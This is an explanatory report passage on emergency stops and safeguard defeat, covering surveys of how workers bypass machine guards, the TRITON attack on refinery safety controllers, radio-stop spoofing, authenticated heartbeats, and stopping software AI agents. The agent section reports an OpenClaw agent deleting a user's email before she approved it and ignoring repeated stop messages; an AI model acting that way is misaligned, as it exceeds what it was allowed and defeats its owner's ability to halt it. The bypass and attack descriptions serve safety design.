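| Missed messages in a row before a stop | Distance the robot may walk without contact | False stops |
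|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 m | About 570 per shift |
| 2 | 1.5 m | About 6 per shift |
| 3 | 2.25 m | About 1 every 17 shifts |

Waiting for a third missed message lets the robot walk only 0.75 m further and would remove nearly all the false stops if messages were lost independently. In practice, lost messages tend to come together, for example when the robot walks behind a steel door. A three-second gap would stop the robot at any of these settings, and avoiding that stop would mean letting it walk more than 4.5 m without contact.

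The right timeout also depends on what a false stop does. Boston Dynamics encourages programmers to use Spot's settle-first command where possible, because an abrupt power cut makes the robot drop. The operator can use a short timeout if a false stop only makes the robot sit down on a flat floor. On a staircase, a false stop may make it fall onto someone below, so a slightly longer timeout could be safer.

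## Why do people disable stops and safeguards, and how often?

A programmer can disable a safeguard on the Spot robot in software by setting its heartbeat timeout to 18 hours. On factory machines, people usually defeat a safeguard by unscrewing a switch or bypassing it with a spare part. Most of the evidence on how often they do this comes from German accident insurers. It mainly covers guards and the switches that monitor them, with very little on e-stop buttons.

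### How the German insurers arrived at 37%

By 2003, inspectors were reporting severe accidents on machines with defeated safeguards, but the accident statistics had no code for such accidents. HVBG, a federation of insurers that later became part of DGUV, therefore set up a study with two questionnaires. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) reports the results.

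The first questionnaire collected general estimates from 940 people in spring and summer 2004, many of them on the insurers' training courses. About 65% were inspectors or company safety specialists, and the rest worked in production or management. Their average estimates were:

| | All respondents | Inspectors | Company safety specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective devices permanently defeated | 14.1% | 14.6% | 12.2% |
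| Protective devices temporarily defeated | 22.7% | 23.5% | 20.0% |
| Machine accidents due to defeat | 24.8% | 22.9% | 22.7% |
| Companies that tolerate defeat | 34.0% | 37.5% | 32.9% |

The first two averages add up to 36.8%, which is the source of the widely quoted 37%. This is a percentage of protective devices, because both questions in the original questionnaire, which DGUV publishes as an annex, ask for that percentage. *Machine safety* (KANBrief, 2012) and *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) describe it correctly, but HVBG's press release, on DGUV's website, wrongly applies it to all stationary industrial machines.

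Even as a share of devices, 37% overstates how many are disabled at any moment, because most of those are disabled only temporarily. If workers disable the temporary group for a tenth of the working day, it adds an average of 2.3% to the 14.1% that are permanently disabled, for a total of 16.4% at a given moment.

The figure is also an estimate, since nobody counted devices. Respondents' estimates of temporary defeat varied widely, averaging 22.7% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If inspectors remember bad workshops better than good ones, surveying more inspectors wouldn't correct the bias. Company specialists gave a lower total of 32%, perhaps because they know their machines better or because they were judging their own employers.

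The questionnaire listed 22 types of protective device but not the e-stop button, so the 37% figure can't be used as a rate for e-stops. People probably defeat e-stop buttons less often, because a button doesn't get in the way until somebody presses it.

### Later and smaller surveys

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports an online survey from 2020 to 2022. Its 839 respondents, mostly safety professionals, estimated that people had defeated safeguards permanently on 10% of machines and temporarily on another 17.2%.

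The drop from 37% to 27% does not by itself show progress, because the first figure is a share of devices in metalworking and the second is a share of machines in all industries. In wood and metal companies, the new estimate was 39.6% of machines. A machine counts if at least one of its devices is defeated. If every machine had two devices and workers defeated each independently with a probability of 20%, 36% of machines would count (1 − 0.8²). So 39.6% of machines may well mean a smaller share of devices than in 2004.

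In the same survey, 57% of respondents thought defeat had become rarer over the previous ten years, and 19% thought it had become more common. An improvement is plausible, but the two surveys can't prove it. DGUV also recruited respondents through trade fairs, journals and social media, so people interested in the subject were more likely to answer.

Other countries have less evidence:

- In Poland, the Central Institute for Labour Protection wrote to 500 industrial companies. Slides published by Riga Stradiņš University give estimates of 9.2% of devices permanently defeated and 4.9% temporarily. But 414 companies never replied, and those with something to hide had good reason not to. Only 23 experts and engineers filled in the questionnaire that asked for these estimates.
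- For Britain, the same slides cite an analysis of 100 accident reports by Steven Shaw (2010), which attributed 12.4% of accidents to defeat. That is half the German estimate of 25%, and it rests on actual accidents. However, 12.4% of 100 accidents is not a whole number, so it may be a share of contributory factors instead.
- In Switzerland, accident insurers joined their German colleagues in making enquiries from 2011. ISSA, the international association of social insurers, says that these showed tampering to be very widespread, but the only percentage it gives is the German 37%.

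EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) reports that defeated safeguards cause about 10,000 occupational injuries a year in Germany. This number is probably based on an estimate by experts that defeated safeguards cause a quarter of machine accidents, so it is no more reliable than that estimate.

### What inspectors found on 202 machines

For the second German questionnaire, inspectors described 202 machines with defeated safeguards that they had found on visits or that employees had pointed out to them. Because the sample included only such machines, it can show how people defeat safeguards but not how often.

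A quarter of the machines were machining centres, and only five were robots. Inspectors listed 279 defeated devices, including 117 electromechanical position switches, which detect whether a guard is closed. Only three were enabling devices, but few of these machines would have had one, so the low number doesn't show that workers rarely defeat them.

A common type of position switch has a separate actuator, a shaped metal tongue on the guard door that enters the switch when the door closes. Inspectors recorded 126 descriptions of how people had defeated a safeguard:

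- In 32% of them, someone had unscrewed the actuator from the door and left it in the switch, so the machine ran with the door open.
- In 18%, another object took the actuator's place.
- In 17%, someone had removed the switch from its mounting.
- In 6%, someone had inserted a spare actuator.

Switch manufacturers told Apfeld and colleagues off the record that they sell far more actuators than switches. Disabling a safeguard took 12 minutes on average. In 19 cases, the machine manufacturer's own service or installation staff had shown how to do it, and ten machines came with a way to do it, such as a code or a key.

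Many workers disabled the safeguard for one task and then left it disabled. In 69% of cases, they didn't restore it for automatic operation, although 90% of the changes were quick to undo.

### What the operator gains

About a quarter of the operators said the benefit of defeating the safeguard was faster work or higher output, and about as many wanted a better view of the process. About 9% said the work required defeating it. Clearing a fault took an estimated 59% longer on average with the safeguard in place, though this figure comes from 68 answers, a few of them very high.

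Suppose clearing a fault takes 16 minutes with the guard working and 10 minutes with it defeated. A worker who takes 12 minutes to defeat the switch makes up that time after two faults.

The danger is much harder to notice. On a scale from 1 to 6, inspectors and safety specialists rated the hazard from defeated safeguards at 4.2 on average, and operators rated it at 2.5. Apfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to operators' experience, since every uneventful shift makes the machine seem safer.

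That experience can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose a defeated guard leads to one injury per 100,000 working hours. Someone who works 1,600 hours a year has about a 2% chance of being injured in any one year, but about a 47% chance of at least one injury over 40 years.

The operators' views are partly secondhand, because in 96 of the 202 cases an inspector answered the questions meant for the operator. The operator helped in only 22 of those 96.

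### A robot cell in the assessment matrix

Insurers developed a table that helps designers spot such incentives before they build a machine, and ISO 14119, the standard for guard interlocks, contains a similar one. The designer lists every task and operating mode, then marks whether the safeguard hinders the task and what a worker would gain by defeating it.

In *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards*, Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah expanded this into a spreadsheet with 72 possible incentives. The user marks which apply and whether their effect is slight or significant. The spreadsheet then rates the probability of bypassing as Low, Moderate, Significant or High.

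One of their examples is a robot cell with an emergency stop function, which acts when someone opens the enclosure or presses the e-stop button. The assessment goes as follows:

1. The task is teaching the robot its programme. The programmer probably wants to watch the gripper from close by, but opening the enclosure stops the robot.
2. The company's safety practitioner marked 16 incentives. Using the safeguard means extra work and takes time, disabling it is easy, the necessary tools are at hand, and management shows too little commitment.
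3. The resulting probability of bypassing is High.
4. For tasks like this, Haghighi and colleagues suggest a special mode with an enabling device and a lower speed, such as a quarter of full speed. The programmer could then work with the enclosure open and would have little reason to defeat the switch. The tools would still be at hand, and management's attitude would be the same.

The example also suggests how someone might disable an e-stop button by accident. If a programmer bridges the whole stop circuit to work with the enclosure open, the button may stop working too. Using a spare actuator in the enclosure switch instead would leave the button working.

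Safety practitioners at four companies tried the spreadsheet on 46 combinations of task and safeguard. On one conveyor, it rated the same interlock High for clearing jams and Moderate for weekly cleaning, a difference that would have been hidden if the safeguard had been rated without its task. The practitioners found the tool useful, though some of the incentives did not apply to their work. Haghighi and colleagues recommend involving operators, because safety staff don't run the machines.

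The list of 72 incentives is probably more useful for finding remedies than for forecasting which safeguards people will defeat. In all 46 cases, the level depended largely on the answer to a separate question in the spreadsheet. Answer A always gave Significant or High, B gave Moderate and C gave Low. A lathe curtain with one incentive to defeat it and a press light curtain with 40 both came out as Moderate. The practitioners who produced the levels also judged their accuracy, which is a weak check.

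### False stops and steering-wheel weights

People are probably more likely to disable a safeguard if it stops the machine for no reason. Suppose a light curtain trips five times a shift without cause and each stop lasts four minutes. The false stops would take up about 4% of an eight-hour shift. Over 220 shifts, the operator would see 1,100 false stops and perhaps one real one, and could easily come to treat every stop as a fault.

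The surveys offer little evidence that people disable safeguards because of false alarms. Haghighi and colleagues include false alarms and trips among their 72 incentives, but none of the 46 assessments lists them. Apfeld and colleagues have no separate category for false stops, so some may be counted under lost time or poor ergonomics. The clearest documented example is Uber's vehicle in Tempe, which suppressed emergency braking for one second because Uber feared false alarms.

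Some Tesla owners also defeated a safeguard by hanging a weight on one side of the steering wheel, which silenced the warnings about keeping their hands on the wheel. The torque sensor registers the weight's steady pull as a hand, much as the pedal at Waterfall probably registered the legs of a collapsed driver as a foot. In June 2018, NHTSA sent a cease-and-desist letter to the company that sold the Autopilot Buddy, a weight made for this purpose.

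The letter covered only one product and did not change the sensor. In 2021, Consumer Reports testers used a weighted chain on the steering wheel to get a Tesla to drive around a test track with nobody in the driver's seat. A weight would not defeat a driver-facing camera. Nobody knows how many drivers used weights because of false warnings and how many did so because they wanted to look at their phones.

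### Workers, designers and managers

German law requires workers to use machines and their safeguards as intended, and some of the evidence supports blaming workers who don't. In the 2006 study, 29% of operators said they willingly accepted the higher risk, and almost a third thought they didn't need a safeguard. Convenience was the second most common reason, after saving time, that the 940 respondents to the general questionnaire gave for why people defeat safeguards.

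*Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022), an article written with DGUV, instead attributes most cases to deficiencies in the machine's protective concept. It treats a machine as unsafe if workers have a strong incentive to defeat its safeguards. Apfeld and colleagues found that 100 of the 202 machines had a safeguard defeated for automatic operation, and 60 of these had no safe way to make the manual interventions that the work required. Workers without a safe method had to either defeat the safeguard or leave the job undone. Another chapter of the same report puts the share of machines without a safe solution at only 30% to 40%.

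People also defeated the safeguards on the other 40 machines, even though these machines had a safe solution. On lathes and milling machines, the usual complaint was that the safeguard slowed the work. On machining centres, it was the poor view. Apfeld and colleagues found this hard to understand, because coolant and flying chips block the view even with the door open.

Managers often know that safeguards have been defeated. In the 2020–2022 survey, half the respondents said a superior had been aware of a case. Where managers tolerated the practice, an estimated 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and 36.8% of respondents reported a resulting accident, compared with 17.9% elsewhere. DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* calls this correlation statistically significant. But the same person reported the tolerance, the defeats and the accidents, and someone who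 knows about one may be more likely to know about the others.

In small companies, 37.1% of machines were affected, compared with 23.1% in large ones. DGUV's report states that everyone who found defeating safeguards at all acceptable worked in a company with fewer than 50 employees. This can't be right, because these people made up 18.6% of the sample and companies of that size supplied only 14% of it.

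Design and management probably account for more safeguard defeat than workers' attitudes do. In the same survey, 63% of respondents named fault-finding and fault clearance among the tasks for which people most often defeat safeguards, and just over half named setup and repair. These are the tasks that a closed guard obstructs most, and carelessness alone would not concentrate defeat there. Carelessness may better explain why so many workers don't restore the safeguard afterwards.

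### Which remedies work?

KANBrief recommends that manufacturers first remove the incentive to defeat a safeguard, then make the safeguard harder to defeat, and finally have the controls detect when someone has defeated it. This order is sensible, but the evidence for each step is limited.

Special operating modes, such as the one suggested for the robot cell, are the main way to remove the incentive. The study's defeated machines included 60 without a safe mode and 40 with one. These figures suggest that such modes help only if more than 40% of machines in service have one, which the study did not measure. At 40%, machines with and without a safe mode are equally likely to be defeated. At 80%, machines without one are six times as likely to be defeated (60 ÷ 20 compared with 40 ÷ 80).

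Coded switches are harder to defeat because they accept only a matching actuator. They would have blocked the substitute objects and perhaps the spare actuators, which together made up about a quarter of the methods that inspectors recorded. But the most common method used the original actuator, which has the right code even when someone takes it off the door. To prevent that, the manufacturer would also have to fix the actuator to the door with screws that workers can't remove. Even then, a worker who needs the door open may find another way, such as bridging the wires.

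A controller can detect some disabled safeguards with a plausibility check. If the machine has received new workpieces all morning but the door switch has not registered an opening, the controller can sound an alarm, prevent the machine from starting or log the event.

Apfeld and colleagues suggest recording how often workers clear faults, so that the company can compare the machine's performance with its specification. They stress that the purpose is not to incriminate the worker. By the operators' own account or an inspector's, 30% of operators already concealed some faults and fixed them themselves. If managers use the log mainly to punish people, more workers will probably hide what they do.

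In the 2020–2022 survey, 72% of respondents chose intelligent safeguards, such as cameras that can tell a person from a machine part, as particularly effective. A clear commitment by management came second with 67%. These are respondents' opinions, and neither German survey tested a remedy. A company with many identical machines could test one fairly cheaply by adding a special mode to half of them and having someone count the defeated switches on unannounced visits.

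## Can an outsider trigger or block a stop?

The workers in the German surveys defeated safeguards so that they could get on with their jobs, but an outsider may want to do harm. An outsider could trigger an unnecessary stop, which wastes time and may leave a machine somewhere dangerous, or block a stop that is needed.

Preventing outsiders from triggering a stop can make it more likely that a legitimate stop is blocked or delayed. Anyone can quickly press an unprotected button, including a prankster. Requiring a badge or password keeps the prankster out, but the check may reject someone in a real emergency or take too long. During a three-second check, a robot arm moving at 250 mm/s travels another 75 cm.

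Suppose a badge reader on a stop button wrongly refuses one legitimate user in 50, and a missed stop does 1,000 times as much harm as a false one. Over 50 real emergencies, the reader causes one missed stop, which does as much harm as 1,000 false ones. The reader is therefore worth having only if it prevents more than 20 false stops per real emergency. Few factories have that many prank stops, and walls and nearby colleagues already keep most outsiders away from the button. Radio signals pass through walls, so a radio-operated stop lacks this protection.

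### False stops on Polish railways

Polish trains carry receivers for an analogue emergency signal called radio-stop, which brakes any train within range. The receivers can't check who sent it. In August 2023, unauthorised signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions over one weekend, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) reports that the men prosecutors charged included a police officer.

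More signals followed on Tuesday 29 August. They stopped 25 passenger trains in four regions and delayed them by seven minutes on average, according to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*. PKP PLK, which manages the rail network, said passengers had been in no danger.

Radio-stop has no connection to the signalling equipment, so it can't change a train's route or a signal, according to a commentator quoted in Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions*. The commentator also says that PKP PLK records several hundred cases of misuse a year, long treated as hooliganism, and that security centres that monitor computer networks can't detect this misuse because it doesn't involve a computer network.

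PKP PLK's president agreed that misuse was fairly common but said the scale of this series needed explaining. According to Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK*, he also defended the system because it had prevented many dangerous events. This is a good argument for leaving the system on until a replacement is ready, since a single collision between passenger trains could kill dozens of people, which is far worse than several hundred short delays a year.

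### Replacing the Polish system

The president announced that PKP PLK would speed up the switch from analogue to digital radios, at a cost of about 200 million zloty, most of it for the train operators. The company had planned to replace the radios gradually while it built a digital railway network called GSM-R.

Progress has been slow. In an undated reply to a parliamentary question, Poland's infrastructure ministry said that GSM-R was in place on about 1,600 km of line, while the current project covers about 13,800 km. The analogue system can be switched off completely only once GSM-R is running. In the meantime, signal posts are getting radios that work with both systems and allow a coded radio-stop signal, which should block unauthorised senders.

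The GSM-R replacement was still incomplete in June 2026, nearly three years after the disruption. Telecompaper's *PKP completes GSM-R tests on new high-speed train line* reports successful tests at 250 km/h on the Central Rail Line, but PKP PLK's *Zaprojektowanie i wykonanie infrastruktury* (2026) shows that the company was still looking for contractors for the second phase, including some to finish work that others had begun.

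A coded signal also has to work on every train that needs it. If a locomotive still has an old receiver, or its new one has the wrong code, a genuine stop signal may fail. Operators therefore have to switch at the same time or run both systems for a while, and outsiders can still use the old signal as long as receivers accept it.

On the digital GSM-R network, an emergency call generally warns drivers by voice, whereas radio-stop brakes the trains automatically. In *Wyzwania eksploatacyjne przejścia od radia analogowego do radia cyfrowego*, a seminar presentation at Poland's Railway Institute, Pawlik (2018) already listed automatic braking and a possible "Radiostop 2.0" among the topics to settle. If the railway gave up automatic braking to keep out pranksters, an incapacitated driver could miss a genuine alarm.

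### The TRITON attack on a refinery

In 2017, attackers tried to disable the shutdown system at a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) names the refinery as Petro Rabigh, but *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) states that no third party has confidently identified the victim.

The attackers' malware, known as TRITON, targeted Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers. E&E News explains that these computers monitor the refinery but don't run it, and that they trigger a protective stop without human approval when conditions become unsafe. The attackers first entered the company's office network, then moved through the plant's control network to the safety controllers. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022),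 the malware's design gave them complete remote control of the safety system.

The US government attributes TRITON to a Russian state research institute and has charged one of the institute's employees. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* that the malware was meant to let the refinery run unsafely while everything appeared normal. No court has tested this allegation.

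Instead, the malware shut the refinery down twice. On 2 June, it accidentally tripped one controller. Schneider Electric's engineers tested the controller, took it back to their laboratory and attributed the stop to a mechanical failure. The refinery restarted after a week, and the attackers kept their access for another two months. On the evening of 4 August, six controllers shut the refinery down again after a comparison of the programs running on their redundant processors failed. The FBI blames bugs in the malware.

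This time the company called in security specialists, who found the malware. The refinery was shut down for ten days. Idaho National Laboratory estimates the lost revenue at about $938,000, which seems low for a refinery.

The false stops therefore exposed an attempt to block real ones. They also show how easily people can misread a stop. The engineers looked for the cause before the June restart, as a good procedure requires, but they looked for a broken part. Jeffries and colleagues recommend training operators to consider a cyberattack when they handle system faults. This seems sensible, at least when a safety controller trips and nobody can find a dangerous condition in the plant.

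### What the attackers could have prevented

If TRITON had worked, the attackers could have kept the safety controllers from shutting the refinery down in an emergency. An accident would still have required something else to go wrong. ICS-CERT's *HatMan* (2017), an analysis by the US government's response team for industrial control systems, notes that a process that is working correctly keeps working when its safety system is disabled.

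Suppose a refinery gets into a dangerous condition once every ten years, and its safety system fails to respond one time in 1,000. An accident then happens about once in 10,000 years. With the safety system disabled, it happens about once in ten years. Over the nine weeks between the two shutdowns, the risk of an accident would be just under 2%. But attackers who can also interfere with the process can cause the dangerous condition themselves. ICS-CERT considered this combination the main danger.

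The redundant processors protected the refinery partly because the attackers had made a mistake. Redundancy works well against random faults, which rarely affect every processor in the same way. Better malware might have changed all the processors identically, causing another common-cause failure, this time a deliberate one, that comparing the processors would not have revealed.

The simplest remedy was a physical key on the controller, which blocks reprogramming when turned to "run", but the refinery had left its controllers open to reprogramming. The FBI recommends controlling access to the keys, sounding an alarm whenever a controller is in programming mode, and keeping the safety system on its own network. If other computers need its data, a one-way gateway can send the data out without letting any commands in.

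ICS-CERT warns that none of these measures is a complete solution. When a plant changes, engineers sometimes have to turn the key to reprogram the controllers. Jeffries and colleagues therefore also recommend protection that has no software to alter, such as relay-based safety circuits and pressure relief valves. Pressure pushes a relief valve open regardless of what the computers are doing.

Schneider Electric fixed the vulnerability in June 2018. Almost four years later, the FBI said that older controllers remained in use and were vulnerable to a similar attack.

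### Weak radio links on American trains and industrial remotes

Some radio links are open to both kinds of attack. American freight trains carry a device on the last wagon that can apply the brakes when the locomotive sends it a radio command. The US cybersecurity agency CISA published a warning about this link in July 2025. Its *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025) explains that an outsider could send brake commands that cause a sudden stop, or could make the brakes fail.

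The weakness is that the device checks messages with a checksum, a number calculated from a message's contents. A checksum reveals whether interference has garbled the message on the way, but not who sent it, because calculating a checksum requires no secret.

The problem affects every version of the protocol, which several manufacturers use. The Association of American Railroads is pursuing new equipment and protocols to replace it. CISA knew of no attacks as of September 2025, and an attacker can't exploit the weakness over the internet. But like the Polish radio-stop, it shows that a weakness can last a long time when many companies' equipment has to work together.

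Industrial remote controls have had similar problems. WaterISAC, a security organisation for American water utilities, summarises an earlier CISA advisory on JUUKO radio remotes. An outsider could have operated or stopped the machine, in part by reusing genuine commands. The manufacturer released new firmware that mitigates the problem, but each owner has to install it.

### Many may stop, few may restart

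Anyone nearby should be able to trigger a stop, because it is urgent and usually harmless. Requiring even a one-minute identity check first could be fatal. The same check before a restart would only delay production by a minute, and a restart may hurt someone who is still inside the machine, so it makes sense to reserve restarts for people who can make sure no one is there.

ISO 13850 requires the e-stop to latch and separates the reset from the restart, but it doesn't specify who may do either. An employer can restrict the restart with a key switch or a login, which would also make it harder for a colleague to unknowingly start a machine with somebody inside.

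This rule limits the harm from a false stop but doesn't prevent one. If a restart takes 20 minutes and somebody presses the button once an hour, the factory loses a third of its production. A camera or a log of each press helps find who pressed it, and small stop zones limit the loss.

The more machines a stop covers, the stronger the case for checking who sent it. Anyone can be allowed to press the stop button on a single robot. But an outsider who halted a city's robotaxis could block the roads, as the stoppage in Wuhan suggests. Few people need to send that command, so they can carry credentials and practise using them. They should still have a backup, such as a second person who can send the command when a login fails.

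### Separate channels and authenticated heartbeats

A separate stop channel can keep working after an attacker has taken over the machine's ordinary controls, but only if the two are truly separate. The Airspeeder's kill switch had its own radio frequency and battery but shared a box with the flight controls. Similarly, an attacker who reaches a computer that can change both the stop channel and the ordinary controls can defeat both.

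A heartbeat also needs protection against imitation. If an outsider can send convincing "keep running" messages, the machine may continue after the operator has pressed stop. An authenticated heartbeat prevents this with a secret key that only the sender and the machine hold:

1. The sender numbers each message and uses the key to calculate a short code from its contents.
2. The machine repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the code doesn't match.
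3. The machine also rejects any number it has already seen, so recordings of old messages are useless.
4. If no valid message arrives before the deadline, the machine stops.

With a 32-bit code, a random guess has a one in 4.3 billion chance of being right. Someone making ten guesses a second would need about 14 years on average.

In practice, the key is the weaker point. If it expires or somebody installs the wrong one, a healthy machine stops. An attacker who takes over the computer that stores it can send false messages with valid codes. ICS-CERT made a similar objection about newer Triconex controllers, calling their digital signatures a stop-gap at best because the engineers' workstation holds the credentials.

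### When jamming becomes a stop button

Authentication can't make a message arrive. Someone who drowns out the radio link with noise doesn't need the key, and the designer has to decide what the machine does when it hears nothing:

| Design of the radio link | If an outsider imitates the signal | If an outsider jams the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Runs until it receives a stop command | False stop | Blocked stop |
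| Runs until it receives an authenticated stop command | No effect | Blocked stop |
| Runs only while it receives a heartbeat | Blocked stop | False stop |
| Runs only while it receives an authenticated heartbeat | No effect | False stop |

The last design is the best for most machines behind a fence, because blocking the signal causes an unnecessary stop instead of preventing a needed one. An unnecessary stop interrupts production but rarely hurts anyone. However, anybody who can jam the signal can stop the machine without a password, perhaps from outside the building. Ordinary interference can also stop it by accident.

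A cable avoids most of this if the machine stays in one place. A mobile machine can use two radio links on different frequencies and keep running as long as either heartbeat arrives, so an attacker has to jam both to stop the machine. A stop command on either link should then override both heartbeats, because a stop button that only silenced one link would leave the machine running.

A longer timeout makes brief jamming less effective but does nothing against somebody who leaves the jammer on.

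Jamming is more dangerous for cars and drones. If robotaxis halt in their lanes when they lose their connection, as Baidu's apparently did in Wuhan, a jammer beside a ring road could cause a crash. A drone that flies home after losing its link is harder to bring down over a crowd than one that cuts its motors, but an attacker could still choose when it turns back. While a machine is bringing itself to a safe state without a link, nobody can stop it by radio.

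## Which lessons carry over to software AI agents?

A software AI agent consists of an AI model and an ordinary program that calls the model repeatedly. Each time, the model reads what has happened so far and writes a command. The program runs the command on a computer or sends it to an online service, then returns the result to the model. The agent has no motor to switch off. Someone can halt it by ending the program, cancelling its passwords or disconnecting the computer, but each of these may leave something running.

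Most of the lessons from machines have a counterpart in software:

| Lesson from machines | Counterpart for an agent | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Put a stop within reach | A control that ends the program without going through the model | Well |
| Count the whole delay | Automatic limits on payments, messages or deletions | Well, and software needs them more because it acts faster |
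| Deal with stored energy | End child processes, scheduled tasks, queued jobs and live credentials | Well, but they are harder to find than a raised arm |
| Choose a safe state | Finish or reverse each step before ending the program | Partly, because some steps can't be reversed |
| Keep the stop independent | Run the stop from a system that the agent can't change | Well in principle, but it is hard to achieve |
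| Remove the reasons for defeating safeguards | Give risky work its own protected mode | Partly |
| Test the stop | Rehearse it on copies of the agent | Better than on most machines |

### Stop messages that had no effect

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a senior AI researcher at Meta, could not stop an agent that was deleting her email. The agent, OpenClaw, runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions by chat. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduces what she wrote about it on X, with a description of her screenshot.

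Yue had asked the agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to delete or archive, but to do nothing until she told it to. It started deleting anyway. She asked from her phone what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then told it to stop, then wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one meant to loop until all the old mail was gone. Yue ran to her Mac mini. She later wrote to the agent that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026).

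Yue blamed compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more. The shortened version left out her instruction to wait. That explains why the agent began deleting, but not why it ignored four new messages. The messages may have waited in a queue while the program ran its commands, or the model may have received them and carried on, but her posts don't show which.

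She had noticed the danger and was willing to stop the agent at once, but the phone in her hand had no stop control. Her messages had no more effect than the button on an unplugged teach pendant. A fairly simple remedy is a control on the phone that makes the computer end the program, whatever the model is doing. The mail service could also require a separate confirmation before deleting more than, say, 20 messages.

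A stop that depends on how the model interprets a message can also be triggered by the wrong person. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) describes an agent that shut itself down at a stranger's request. A control outside the model could have checked who was asking, and it would also have worked for Yue.

The rule that anyone standing next to a robot should be able to stop it carries over less well to software agents, because anyone on the internet can reach an agent with a public email address. It makes more sense to give the stop to the owner and a few colleagues, as with a stop for a whole fleet of robotaxis, and to make sure that at least one of them can always use it.

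### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Yue needed a few minutes to reach her computer, and a program with access to financial markets can cause huge losses in that time. On 1 August 2012, a faulty trading program at the US stockbroker Knight Capital bought and sold shares for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Like an AI agent, the program acted through live accounts faster than people could follow, though it contained no AI model.

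The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the fault developed over nine years:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg, which split a customer's order into smaller ones. It left the code on its servers. The function had a counter that ended the buying or selling once the customer's order was complete.
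2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. The function could no longer tell when to stop.
3. In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg.
4. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started the old function. From 212 customer orders, the system made over 4 million trades.

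An automatic stop had been out of order for seven years, and nobody noticed because nobody used the function. Faults in the stop circuits of machines go unnoticed for the same reason.

Knight also had warning of the error. An internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified it between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

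After the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a huge position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, reaching about $6.65 billion. At that rate, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second, about as long as the men in Ikeda's experiment took to press a button they were expecting to use.

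Knight's technicians then looked for the fault while the system was still trading. They tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, but those servers then started running Power Peg as well. The attempted repair made the problem worse, just as moving a robot arm the wrong way can further injure a person it has trapped.

The SEC concluded that Knight's staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. If the loss had grown at a constant rate, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million. Knight knew how to automate this kind of stop, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when they exceeded their loss limits.

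The law already required automatic limits when the accident happened. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits. Knight paid $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

Since January 2018, European rules have required something closer to an e-stop. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, which would help it stop one faulty program without stopping the others. Cancelling orders doesn't undo completed trades, so Knight would still have owned whatever it had already bought.

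Owners of AI agents can copy the automatic limits almost directly. If an agent may spend $500 a day, the payment service should refuse any payment that would take the total over $500. If the spending only appeared on a dashboard, an employee would still have to step in, and most of the delay that Knight had would remain.

### SIGTERM and SIGKILL

Once somebody decides to stop an agent, the computer can end the program in two main ways, which resemble the stop categories for machines. On Linux and macOS, one program can send another a signal:

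- SIGTERM asks the program to end. The program can save its work and close its connections first, but a faulty program may ignore the signal.
- SIGKILL makes the operating system end the program immediately. The program can't block the signal or run any more of its own code.

A common arrangement, much like a category 1 stop, is to send SIGTERM, wait, and send SIGKILL if the program is still running. By default, Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, waits 10 seconds, and Kubernetes, which manages large numbers of containers, waits 30.

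SIGTERM has the same weakness as a category 1 stop. It relies on the program's own code to clean up, just as a category 1 stop relies on the drive's ordinary electronics to brake. With an AI agent, it is safer to have ordinary code with a short list of permitted actions do the cleanup. If the program passes the job to the model, the model that was causing the harm keeps its access for another 30 seconds.

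### Stopping halfway through a payment

Suppose an agent is paying an invoice for $8,000. It marks the invoice "in progress" in the company's database, sends the payment order to the bank, waits for confirmation and then marks the invoice "paid". Someone stops it partway through:

| When the stop comes | After an immediate kill | After a controlled stop |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent sends the order | No money has moved, but the invoice still says "in progress" | The program changes the invoice back to "unpaid" |
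| After the order, before the bank replies | The company doesn't know whether the money has moved | The program asks the bank and records the answer |
| After the reply, before the last database change | The money has gone, but the invoice still says "in progress" | The program marks the invoice "paid" |

After an immediate kill, all three invoices look the same in the database. An employee who assumes that a payment failed and sends it again may pay the supplier twice, while one who assumes that it went through may leave the supplier unpaid. A unique reference number on each payment order reduces the risk of paying twice if the bank recognises a repeated number and ignores the second order.

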